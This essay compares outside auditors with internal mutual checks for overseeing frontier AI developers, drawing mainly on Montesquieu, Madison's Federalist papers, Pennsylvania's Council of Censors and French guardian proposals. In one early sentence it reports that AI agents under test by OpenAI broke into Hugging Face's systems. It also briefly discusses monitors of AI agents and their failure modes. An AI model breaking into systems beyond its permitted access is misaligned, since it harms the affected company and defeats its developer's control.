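# External oversight and internal mutual checks in the governance of frontier AI

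## What it means to oversee from outside or from inside

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. The developer is the company that trains such a model and decides on its use and release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People outside these companies can see little of how they build, test and safeguard their models, but bear much of the risk if a model fails.

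*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, divides oversight into monitoring a system in operation, detecting risks or failures, and intervening when necessary. There are two broad ways to assign this work. External oversight is supervision by a body that the overseen party does not appoint, pay or direct, such as a state supervisor that inspects banks. With internal mutual checks, parts of one institution or system can each block or expose the others, as when a company requires two directors to sign any large payment.

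Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own statements about its models may draw on deep inside access, but lack the credibility of statements from people with no stake in the result. Outside assessors may have no such stake, but they often see too little to judge the risk. Neither the industry nor those who want to audit it propose to rely on external oversight or internal checks alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, holds that outside assessments complement internal safety processes rather than replace them, and Brundage and colleagues take the same view of audits. How far each kind of oversight can be relied on, and under what conditions, remains in dispute.

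The choice between outside and inside oversight became urgent in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI named four outside assessors in the same week that California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". By then the debate had shifted to the terms of outside oversight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

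### Where the boundary lies

Whether an overseer counts as outside depends on where one draws the boundary. An internal audit unit, for example, works within a company and examines its controls, but reports to the board rather than to management. The profession treats that reporting line as essential. The Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), a guide from a professional body for internal auditors, describes a model in which management manages the risks and an independent audit function reports directly to the governing body. A product team would see the internal auditor as an outsider because the team neither hires nor directs the auditor, while a regulator would see a member of the company's staff.

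The word "independent" can mean separate from the team whose work is being checked or separate from the whole company. Microsoft says that its safety framework is subject to "independent internal audit". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, gave Microsoft half marks on this point because the wording leaves it unclear whether the auditors review how well the controls on frontier risks work or only whether staff follow the procedure. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that internal assessors can carry out open-ended tests of a model if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran the original tests. Microsoft and the Forum use the word in the first sense, whereas Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be third parties.

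Nor does it help much to ask where the overseer works. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include among their options an internal audit function that the developer outsources entirely, so that the auditors work for another firm while serving the developer's board. An embedded evaluator is in the reverse position: an outside assessor who works within a developer, with access to internal models, data or staff. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a blunter test, which is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. (Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and so have an interest in the subject.)

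Many real arrangements are partly external and partly internal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams at the outside organisations that assess it, and choose which OpenAI employees the assessors speak to. An outside overseer can also give up its position by delegating checks to the company it oversees. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and that two crashes killed 346 people.

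Software can also be external in one sense and internal in another. A program that monitors an AI model's outputs is outside the model, and in a sound design the model cannot alter it. But the developer wrote the program, runs it and can switch it off. The program can alert the developer to the model's misbehaviour, but it does not protect the public if the developer chooses to ignore the warning.

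### Three levels

The choice between external oversight and internal mutual checks arises at three levels, in relations between the state and companies, among the departments of one company, and among the components of one software system. Each level has clear examples of both.

| Level | External oversight | Internal mutual checks |
|---|---|---|
| State and company | A bank supervisor, with funds from the state or a levy, can withdraw a bank's licence | Banks in a clearing house examine their fellow members and can expel one that fails |
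| Departments of a company | An internal auditor examines a product team's controls and reports to the board | Each station at a rocket launch can hold the countdown with one "no-go" |
| Components of a software system | A separate program records what an AI agent does, and the agent cannot edit the record | Two programs must both approve a payment, and either can refuse it |

The members of the clearing house were separate firms, but they acted as parts of one institution when they checked one another. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a common clearing house, which examined a member when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Statute later gave this task to an external supervisor, so banking had mutual checks first.

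Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on older practice for the rule that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) should not write the log of its own actions. For the same reason, a trader does not settle their own trades.

An oversight arrangement that works at one level may not work at another. An official who hides a problem risks a job and a reputation, and Rosenbacke and colleagues include this risk in their definition of control, which requires a person with something to lose. A monitoring program has nothing to lose, so at the level of software the design has to ensure that problems are reported. A fault or malicious instruction that affects the monitored component should not also stop the monitor from reporting it. When several checkers tend to miss the same errors, engineers call this correlated failure.

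### What an overseer needs

An overseer at any level needs access to the relevant information, competence to read it, independence, and power to act on what it finds. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a similar list of information, authority, independence and time. Competence belongs on the list because an inspector can have the right document and fail to understand it. A lack of time restricts all the others. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The evaluators' own voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

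Gomez and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: structural information such as safety policies and organisation charts, procedural information such as internal reports, operational information such as staff interviews and incident records, and technical information such as logs, code and test results. Technical access allows better assurance but raises the risk that secrets leak. A developer that restricts an overseer's access may therefore have a sound security reason, or it may be hiding something, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

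Competence in evaluating frontier AI is scarce because the science is young. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to conclude much from test results beyond the specific setting of the test. Both a developer's own staff and outsiders face these problems.

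An overseer is independent when it has a reason to speak up and no strong reason to stay silent. This depends on more than money. NASA has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts, and gives that team its own managers as well as its own budget because it considers one kind of separation insufficient. Independence can also be hard to combine with expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers.

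An overseer's power can range from asking a question to stopping an activity. Bank supervisors start with a question, move to a warning and then an order, and end with measures such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. In the case of most AI developers, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Publishing still gives them power where customers, investors or courts respond to it.

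An overseer can have three of these, access, competence and power, and still fail. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron, had access to the company's books, accountants trained to read them, and the power to refuse to sign the accounts. But Enron also paid Andersen millions, which gave it a reason not to object. Andersen signed, and both firms collapsed. A single case cannot establish how much the fees influenced that decision.

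Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023 even though FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, did not depend on the bank's goodwill, had voiced concerns for years, and had used many of its broad powers. It never used the strongest ones. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening, so the law may have been partly at fault. Even so, a power has little effect if nobody expects the overseer to use it, because warnings lose their force once the recipient knows that no order will follow.

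### Who guards the guardians

Any overseer raises the question the Roman poet Juvenal asked when writing about husbands who put their wives under guard: who will guard the guards? Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, contrasts this with a more hopeful line in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, each guard needs another, without end. Having each guard watch several others reduces the number required, but the capacity to watch eventually runs out.

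Advocates of external oversight answer the question of who checks the overseer by proposing another overseer. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, on the model of the American board that oversees company auditors. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), a November opinion piece on the White House accord, has the same question at its head: "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments. Each added body moves the question up one level. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one", and that this applies to the supervisor they propose.

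A chain of overseers therefore has to end somewhere, and Hurwicz suggests several places. It can end with people he calls intervenors, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough standing to discourage it in others. Glaucon in effect assumed that all guardians are like this. It can also end with a device that enforces a rule without a human guard, such as one that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Finally, if the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them and have an incentive to do so. Voters are also under the authority of the lowest guards, so the chain becomes a loop.

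Hurwicz also describes how a chain of overseers can fail. The members of one agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, so each added layer of supervisors had a reason to keep quiet. This is an extreme form of capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which also advanced their own careers. Hurwicz draws some comfort from this, since the officials needed only self-interest to do the right thing.

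Internal mutual checks respond to Juvenal by making the guards watch each other. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, whom a simple chain would leave unwatched. If guard 1 steals, guard 2 should report the theft, and if guard 2 says nothing, guard 3 should report guard 2. If guard 3 also says nothing, only guard 1, the thief, is left to report guard 3. The theft is therefore exposed if either guard 2 or guard 3 is honest, but the arrangement fails if all three agree to share the treasure.

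Hurwicz says explicitly that the circle succeeds if watching produces truthful behaviour. It does not when there is collusion, meaning that overseers cooperate with each other, or with those they oversee, to hide what they should report. Guards who watch each other need a motive to report what they see. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, looked for that motive in the rival ambitions of office-holders.

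## The constitutional case for powers that check each other

Madison started from the work of the French judge Montesquieu, who observed in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that people who hold power tend to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. Montesquieu did not expect good character to prevent this, since he thought even virtue needs limits. In Book XI, he proposed arranging a government so that "power should be a check to power".

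The best-known chapter of Book XI, *Of the Constitution of England*, defines political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe. Citizens have it when the government gives them no reason to fear one another. Montesquieu thought that safety was threatened when one body held several powers. A body that both makes laws and carries them out can write tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. If it also judges, it can plunder the country through its laws and ruin any citizen through its verdicts. He therefore wanted a separation of powers, which gives functions such as making rules, acting on them and judging disputes to different holders.

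Montesquieu thought that the separation of powers could survive only if the powers could check each other. In his view, a legislature that nobody could restrain would grant itself whatever authority it wanted and soon destroy the other powers. The executive therefore needs a power of rejecting, which is the right to annul a rule that someone else has made. It should not also have a power of resolving, the right to make or amend rules, because a prince with that power would be a lawmaker. The legislature may not halt the executive in the middle of its work, which often has to be quick, but it may examine how the executive has carried out the laws and punish ministers who gave bad advice.

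Checks and balances give each holder of power a means to resist the others. They require functions to overlap in part. A veto, for example, gives the executive a small share of lawmaking.

Montesquieu saw that dividing the offices of government achieves little if the same group fills them all. Venice had separate bodies to make laws, execute them and judge, but their members all came from the same nobility, and he concluded that they amounted to "almost one and the same power". He also saw that bodies able to block each other might produce "repose or inaction". Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, points out that he dismissed this problem by saying that events would force the bodies to move, and to move together. Vile also notes that Montesquieu's courts only apply fixed laws and cannot check the other branches, which is far from the role American judges later took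 on.

### Why the branches have to overlap

In 1787 and 1788 Madison, Jay and Hamilton published *The Federalist*, essays supporting the proposed American constitution. They were campaigning for its ratification and chose examples that helped their case. Opponents had objected that the constitution broke Montesquieu's rule that the three branches of government be kept separate. The president could veto laws, for instance, and the Senate would try impeachments.

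Madison replied in *Federalist 47* that the opponents had misread the rule. He agreed that collecting all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". But Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king could veto any law and appointed the judges, and one house of the legislature was the highest court. Madison argued that Montesquieu can only have meant that whoever holds the whole of one power must not hold the whole of another. Madison then went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the branches completely apart. Maryland's constitution declared that the powers should be separate forever, but had the legislature appoint the head of the executive.

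So far this shows only that some overlap is permissible. *Federalist 48* makes the stronger claim that overlap is necessary, because a separation that exists only on paper will not last. Power tends to encroach, and written limits, which Madison called "parchment barriers", cannot by themselves stop a stronger branch.

Madison's main evidence came from Virginia, whose constitution emphatically required the separation of powers. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature had still taken over executive and judicial business. The governor and judges were unlikely to object, because they depended on the legislature for their pay and, in some cases, for their posts. If they did object, the legislature could pass its encroachment as a law that bound them. Jefferson did not think that a large, elected legislature was any safer, since 173 despots would be as oppressive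 as one. Madison added Pennsylvania, where an official review had recorded many breaches by the legislature. Two states picked by an advocate are thin evidence of how often written limits fail. Jefferson's explanation is more persuasive, because it would apply wherever an overseer depends for a living on the party it is supposed to resist.

Madison considered the legislature the most dangerous branch of a republic because it had popular support and controlled the money. Its powers were also hard to define, so it could hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure, whereas overreach by the executive or the courts would be easier to spot. His test for where to place the strongest checks is who can expand their power without anyone noticing. Many later writers fear the executive more than the legislature, but the test does not depend on which branch is the most dangerous.

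### Why the public cannot settle every dispute

If written limits do not enforce themselves, one option is for the people who adopted them to do so. Jefferson proposed that any two of the three branches, by a two-thirds vote in each, be able to call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. In *Federalist 49* Madison accepted that the people are the source of all legitimate power and that appeals to them should remain possible on great occasions, but he rejected such appeals as the regular means of keeping the branches within their limits.

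Madison thought the voting rule had a gap, because a legislature that won over another branch, or even a third of that branch's members, could prevent a convention. He also thought frequent appeals to the people would make the government seem defective, weaken the respect that keeps it stable, and stir up public passions. Recent constitutional conventions had been calm, but he doubted that later ones would be, because the recent ones had met under the threat of war, when people set party quarrels aside.

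Madison's greatest objection to these appeals to the public was that the wrong side would usually win. The executive and the judges would make most of the appeals, since the legislature was the likely offender. But judges and officials are few, and most voters do not know them. Legislators are numerous, live among the voters, and have friends and relatives everywhere, so they would argue their case better. They would probably also win seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. Even when the legislature's offence was too flagrant to excuse, people would decide according to party and personality. Madison went on to argue in *Federalist 50* that holding the appeals on fixed dates would not solve the problem.

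Much of this argument is about timing and attention, and it also applies to other kinds of public pressure. The public can respond to a flagrant breach once it is known, but it is poorly placed to police the boundary between two offices from week to week, particularly when one of them is much better at presenting its case.

### Madison's conditions, and a veto that met them

Madison concluded in *Federalist 51* (1788) that because all these "exterior provisions" were inadequate, the "interior structure" of the government had to make its parts keep each other in their places. He then set out what this requires, which a veto from 1973 helps illustrate. That year Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep troops in combat without its approval. President Richard Nixon vetoed the resolution, and Congress overrode his veto.

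Each department needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Nixon was chosen in a national election. If Congress had chosen the president instead, it could have picked someone who would sign whatever it passed. Madison made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and because a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

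Pay matters for the same reason. Madison wrote that if the legislature controlled the income of the president or the judges, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". The American constitution forbids Congress to raise or cut a president's salary during the term, so Congress could not use Nixon's salary to punish him for his veto or reward him for giving way.

Officials also need the constitutional means to resist. Madison considered giving the executive an absolute veto but had doubts, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead linking the executive to the weaker house of the legislature, so that the executive would have an ally inside the stronger branch. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, describes the constitution's solution, a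 veto that two-thirds of each house can override. To block a law, a president therefore needs the support of more than a third of at least one house, and Nixon fell short of that in both.

The means to resist are of little use to officials who don't want to resist, so Madison wanted them to have "personal motives" as well. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", which requires tying officials' personal interests to the rights of their offices. Nixon would have had less power if he had signed the War Powers Resolution, and members of Congress, who hold the constitutional power to declare war, had more power once it passed. Each side could act selfishly and still defend a boundary that mattered to the public. Tying interests to offices in this way gives guards who watch each other a motive to report and resist that they would otherwise lack.

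Finally, Madison called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government and mutual checks "auxiliary precautions". Members of the House faced the voters again in 1974, but Nixon was in his second term and could not run again, so elections did little to restrain him and the mutual checks mattered more. Those checks did not settle the matter permanently. Presidents of both parties have since disputed that parts of the resolution bind them, and it resembles a parchment barrier when neither Congress nor the courts challenge them.

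Madison expected the legislature to be stronger than the executive. He proposed to weaken the legislature by dividing it into two houses with different modes of election, and to strengthen the executive. He also considered protecting minorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but called this a precarious security because such an authority might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. His objection to an independent authority applies to any overseer who answers to nobody, but has less force against one whom elected officials appoint for a limited term and can remove for misconduct.

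### When loyalty to a party overrides loyalty to an office

Madison's design assumes that officials care about the power of their own branch. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Levinson and Pildes, 2006) argues that they usually don't, because political parties, which formed soon after the constitution came into force, changed what ambitious politicians want. Voters reward members of Congress for what their party achieves, and seldom for defending the rights of Congress. Members therefore gain little by restraining the president when their party controls both Congress and the presidency, but they have strong reason to resist when the opposing party holds the presidency. In a 2007 lecture, summarised in NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes concluded that the central dynamic of government is competition between parties rather than between branches.

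A veto from 2019 fits their account. President Donald Trump had declared a national emergency to spend more on a border wall than Congress had granted. Congress voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him because most Republicans voted with their president. Those Republicans held the same office as the members who had overridden Nixon, and Congress's control of spending was at stake. All the formal conditions for a check were in place, but most of them had a personal motive to side with their party. In effect, Congress and the presidency had come to resemble the tribunals of Venice, where one group held several offices.

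The wider record also supports the objection. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the occasions when Congress seriously checked the executive, among them Watergate, the 1975 Church Committee's inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings. All took place while Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. But a list of famous confrontations leaves out quieter resistance, and Congress has sometimes checked a president from its own majority party. In 1937, a Senate with a large Democratic majority shelved Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court, although he was a Democrat who had just won a landslide.

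Defenders of Madison have given several answers. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts that the parties now do some of the checking, but argues that members of Congress should still protect their institution. If they defend its rights only against the other party's president, it argues, the separation of powers has broken down. This keeps Madison's theory as a standard for members' conduct, but concedes the critics' point about how they actually behave. Postell (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of Political Parties in America*, argues that parties have strengthened the legislature and checked the accumulation of executive power. Legislators acting alone can hardly resist a president, and a party lets them act together. This works best, however, when the party does not also hold the presidency.

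Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, finds both accounts incomplete because they overlook disagreement within parties. He examines the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Trump, as well as attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security, and argues that one cannot predict conflict between the branches just from whether one party controls both. The 1973 override supports his argument, because Democrats held fewer than two-thirds of the seats in each house and needed Republicans to vote against their own president.

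The most practical reply treats loyalty as something institutions can shape. *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law* describes mechanisms that generate loyalty to each of the three branches, and reforms that could strengthen or weaken it. On this view, Levinson and Pildes have identified a condition for effective checks that Madison did not secure. He tied an official's interest to the office through election, pay and power, but said little about what happens when the official's next job, or the esteem of colleagues, depends on someone outside the office. A check can then fail even if nobody has bribed or threatened the official who should use it.

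Party loyalty can also produce too much resistance. A disciplined opposition that controls one house can block measures because they would help the president, even if they don't threaten the house's powers. *The Classic Concept* therefore counts gridlock as a weakness of the American system. Montesquieu left this problem for the course of events to resolve.

### Building checks within one branch

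If Congress will not check a president of its own party, the checks may have to come from inside the executive. Katyal (2006), a law professor who later represented the American government before the Supreme Court, proposes this in *Internal Separation of Powers*. He considers the executive the most dangerous branch today and wants the bureaucracy to restrain it. Departments with overlapping responsibilities, such as State and Defense, would each have to review certain decisions, so that the president would hear disagreement before acting. Civil servants would be protected from dismissal for unwelcome advice. Agencies would have to report to Congress, and an impartial official would settle disputes between agencies.

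The design falls short of Madison's conditions because the president appoints the heads of the departments and can dismiss them, so the departments do not fully have wills of their own. Katyal relies instead on secure tenure, as Madison did for judges, and on the professional pride of people who expect to outlast any one president. This pride differs from ambition, since career officials may defend the facts or the rules of their profession without wanting more power for themselves. They may also defend their habits and budgets, and their departments can delay good decisions as well as bad ones.

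Metzger (2009), another law professor, replied in *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* that neither internal nor external checks work well alone. A president can override or bypass executive staff unless Congress and the courts support them. Congress can protect their positions and require them to report to it, and courts can look harder at a decision that ignored the government's own experts. Congress and the courts also need these staff to produce records, findings and warnings, because they see little of what happens inside the executive.

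Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal departments, depend on both inside access and outside protection. They work inside the department and know its files, and Congress relies on their reports. But the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. If the person at the top can abolish an internal check, it will last only as long as someone outside deters them from doing so. In any institution that combines internal and external oversight, insiders can likewise share what they know with outsiders, who can protect them in return.

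### Carrying the theory to a society with powerful AI

Recent writers have extended the theory in two directions. Some model software on the branches of government, as Chang does with three branches in *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*. Others consider how AI will affect the balance of power in society. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four.

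Under the paper's test, a system qualifies if others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. The paper does not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. A fraud-detection system qualifies when a bank freezes an account because of its output. A market does not, because it has no identifiable boundary and no single source of decisions. The paper assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and traces how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power moves among the four.

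The test identifies power that needs checking, but a holder of such power cannot necessarily check others. Madison's first condition is already hard for an AI system to meet, since a company usually trains the system, pays to run it and can replace it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves assign a university or research laboratory to the state or to enterprises according to who funds it and whom it answers to. By that standard, most AI systems belong with the enterprises. Counting such a system as a separate power could repeat the Venetian mistake of treating several offices as several powers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would reply that formal control means little once institutions depend on a system too heavily to remove it. That dependence is a good reason to restrain the system and its owner, but it does not give the system a will independent of the owner's.

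In the tentative notes of *rosehadshar's Shortform*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, asks what checks and balances are for. She considers preventing any one actor from gaining too much power and preventing unchecked power, but prefers the broader purpose of preserving something like kindness and integrity in the whole system. Between equals, such as two citizens or two states, this takes rules and a way to enforce them. Between unequals, such as a government and its citizens or a very capable AI and a human, it takes good information in both directions and some way to keep their interests aligned. One way is for each side to depend on the other and so have "hard leverage" over it.

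AI may weaken leverage of this kind most. Hadshar lists taxation by citizens among the things that keep a government aligned with its people, and a government that drew its income from automated industry would need those citizens less. *Liberty by Design* argues similarly that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their human employees might refuse, and that automation removes those employees. Katyal's internal checks consist of such people. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar also doubts that checks which evolved over centuries to work at human speed will carry over to AI, and asks whether someone with a vast AI workforce could bypass them. These forecasts lack direct evidence so far, but they identify which of Madison's conditions to watch. The laws on appointment, pay and vetoes could remain in force while the people with a motive to use them disappeared.

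Hadshar also sees an opportunity for developers to train AI systems to follow certain rules and let others verify that they do, which would make the rules self-enforcing. Madison dismissed written limits because officials could ignore them, but that objection would not apply to a system that reliably could not break a rule. Such verification would have to be far more dependable than current methods allow. Writing good rules would also matter more, since perfect enforcement would apply a bad rule as strictly as a good one, with no official who might hesitate to carry it out. Hadshar therefore lists the rules for changing the rules among the things to settle, because whoever controlled them could rewrite every other limit.

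## The constitutional case for an outside guardian

Madison relied on office-holders to defend their own powers, but party loyalty can stop them from doing so. The alternative is a guardian, a separate body whose task is to keep the office-holders within the rules. A guardian has no rival power of its own to defend, so it needs another reason to speak up. Somebody also has to choose its members. Pennsylvania tried such a body in 1783, and Madison used its record to argue against the idea.

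### Pennsylvania's Council of Censors

Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 gave lawmaking to a single elected house, and no second chamber or governor could block a law. As a check, Section 47, which Meader (1899) reprints in *The Council of Censors*, instead had voters elect a Council of Censors every seven years, with two members for Philadelphia and two for each county. The censors would serve for one year and had to find out whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the constitution, whether taxes had been fair, and how public money had been spent.

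The censors could summon people and papers, publicly censure officials, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws, but they could not annul a law themselves. The constitution gave them alone the power to call a convention to amend it, which required the agreement of two-thirds of all the members.

The first Council of Censors met in November 1783. Its minutes record that it appointed a committee to look for breaches of the constitution, but soon became mainly concerned with whether to replace it. In January 1784 a majority wanted a second house, a governor with a veto, and judges whom the assembly could not easily dismiss. By the minority's count, the majority won a key vote 12 to 10, but calling a convention required 18 votes. The minority called everything the majority did afterwards "factious" and illegal. The majority also proposed to abolish the council, and the minority objected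 that this would leave no check on the encroachments of power.

Pennsylvania's Council of Censors never called a convention. In 1790 the state adopted a new constitution that added a second legislative house and a governor's veto and dropped the council. Vermont had copied the council in 1777 and kept it for almost a century. Vermont's version had 13 members, who could not also sit in the legislature or the executive. Conventions it called amended the state's constitution several times.

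### Which of Madison's objections apply to any guardian

Madison argued in *The Federalist 50* that periodic reviews are hard to time well. If they are frequent, the reviewers judge recent acts while tempers are still high. If they are rare, the prospect of censure in ten or twenty years will hardly deter a legislature set on some project, and the damage may be done by then. A permanent guardian avoids this dilemma because it doesn't meet at fixed intervals, although courts and auditors also tend to review acts after the fact.

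Madison next complained that leading censors had served in the government under review. Two had been vice-presidents of the state and fourteen had sat in the assembly, so they were partly judging their own conduct. A rule on who may serve can address this, but Madison replied that it would bring in less able people who owed their election to the same parties.

Madison also wrote that the council split into "two fixed and violent parties", with the same names on opposite sides of every question, however unrelated. He inferred that passion had decided the votes, because people who reason coolly about many separate questions will divide in different ways. The minutes for January 1784 fit his description, since the nine members who voted against the proposed amendments also signed the dissent. But those votes all concerned one subject, so they are weaker evidence than the pattern he described.

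Factions are a danger to any guardian whose members owe their positions to parties. Madison thought parties would disappear only in a general emergency or under a tyranny. Appointment rules can reduce the danger, but the people who make the appointments usually belong to parties too.

Finally, Madison thought that the censors had misread the constitution in several cases, and he knew of no case in which their decisions had changed what the government did. In one dispute the legislature rejected their reading and prevailed. Any guardian can misread the rules, but the censors were easy to ignore because their decisions bound nobody. A post on the blog dhalikias applies the same objections to the American courts and concludes that judges can't be ignored in this way, because they have the final word, but are still open to the charge of partisanship.

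Madison conceded that a single experiment in unusual circumstances was not conclusive. In *Federalist 48*, he had also cited the same censors' official review as proof of the legislature's breaches. The censors found and reported those breaches but could not stop them.

Later writers have mostly been dismissive of the council. An encyclopedia entry, *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, calls it the constitution's strangest institution and says it was too divided to do anything. Meader traced the idea to the censors of Rome and the ephors of Sparta, officials who supervised public conduct. He thought it had reached Pennsylvania's radicals through classical education and perhaps through Rousseau.

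The historian Angus Harwood Brown disputes this account of the council's origins and purpose. He argues that the council came from a new American theory, in which a constitution puts the will of the people into writing and therefore ranks above ordinary laws. Colonists who feared an overreaching legislature wanted someone to enforce that ranking. On this view, the council was the first institution designed to enforce a written constitution, decades before the Supreme Court took on the task in 1803. Brown also argues that the framers of the federal constitution rejected an independent guardian because they disliked Pennsylvania's radical democracy. If he is right, their decision is weaker evidence against guardians in general than it seems. His argument does not answer Madison's complaints about how the censors behaved.

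### Sieyès's jury and Constant's king

French revolutionaries took up the same problem. Meader describes a 1793 plan for a national grand jury to protect people from oppression by the legislature or the executive. It would have one citizen elected from each department. The jury could send offenders to the courts but could not punish them.

Two years later Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a leading theorist of the revolution, proposed a stronger body. He argued that a constitution is either a set of binding laws or nothing, and that binding laws need someone to enforce them. His constitutional jury would have 108 members and replace a third of them each year, choosing the replacements from departing legislators. It could annul acts that broke the constitution and, from time to time, propose amendments. Unlike the censors, it would sit permanently and issue binding rulings.

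Historians usually describe Sieyès's constitutional jury as the ancestor of the modern constitutional court. Brown (2024), in *Sieyès's Constitutional Jury, the Pennsylvania Council of Censors*, instead places it in a tradition of openly political guardians that owed something to Pennsylvania. The distinction affects how one judges the design, because a court is supposed to be above politics and the jury's members, as former legislators who chose their own successors, plainly were not.

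The French assembly rejected the plan. One deputy, Antoine Thibaudeau, objected that a body strong enough to restrain the others would need someone to restrain it. France nevertheless tried a version in 1799, when the constitution that brought Napoleon to power created a Senate that could annul unconstitutional acts. Senators held their seats for life, so Napoleon could not threaten to dismiss them, but from 1803 he rewarded some of them with estates that brought large incomes. The Senate approved each of his steps from consul to emperor, and deposed him only in 1814, after foreign armies had entered Paris.

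In *Principles of Politics* (1815), Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French writer who had opposed Napoleon, argued that the legislature, the executive and the courts must work together, and that when they collide, some force has to put them back in their places. If one of the three held this force, he reasoned, that branch would use it to destroy the others. The force therefore had to belong to someone outside them whose only interest was preserving the balance. Constant called it the neutral power and gave it to a hereditary king.

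Constant's king could dismiss ministers, dissolve the assembly and pardon offenders, but he left the governing to his ministers. He already held the highest position in the country, so he had no higher office to seek. His main powers also passed the decision on to others, because voters chose the next assembly after a dissolution, and new ministers still had to work with the assembly.

Madison had dismissed a hereditary guardian as a precarious security, and events in France supported his view. In 1830 Charles X dissolved a newly elected assembly before it could meet, restricted the vote and censored the press. Parisians overthrew him within days. Brazil's constitution of 1824 adopted Constant's idea but gave the neutral power to an emperor who also headed the executive. This removed the separation on which the argument depends, because a guardian that also governs has interests of its own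 to protect.

### A court or a president

Constant's idea came up again a century later in a dispute between two lawyers. Hans Kelsen had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, which set up a constitutional court, and he served as a judge on that court. Carl Schmitt, a German who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931) that a court was the wrong choice of guardian.

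In Schmitt's view, a judge applies a settled rule to established facts. When people disagree about what the constitution itself means, there is no settled rule to apply, and whoever ends the disagreement makes a political decision. He thought courts that made such decisions would become political bodies and would usually act too late. He also rejected parliament, because he saw it as divided among parties and interest groups. As the constitution's guardian he chose the German president, who was elected by the whole people for seven years and could dissolve parliament and issue emergency decrees. He cited Constant's idea of a neutral power in support.

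Kelsen replied the same year in *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He denied that judging is ever mechanical. Statutes routinely leave choices to judges, so making law and applying it differ in degree. If the need to choose disqualified courts from constitutional cases, it would also disqualify them from many ordinary ones.

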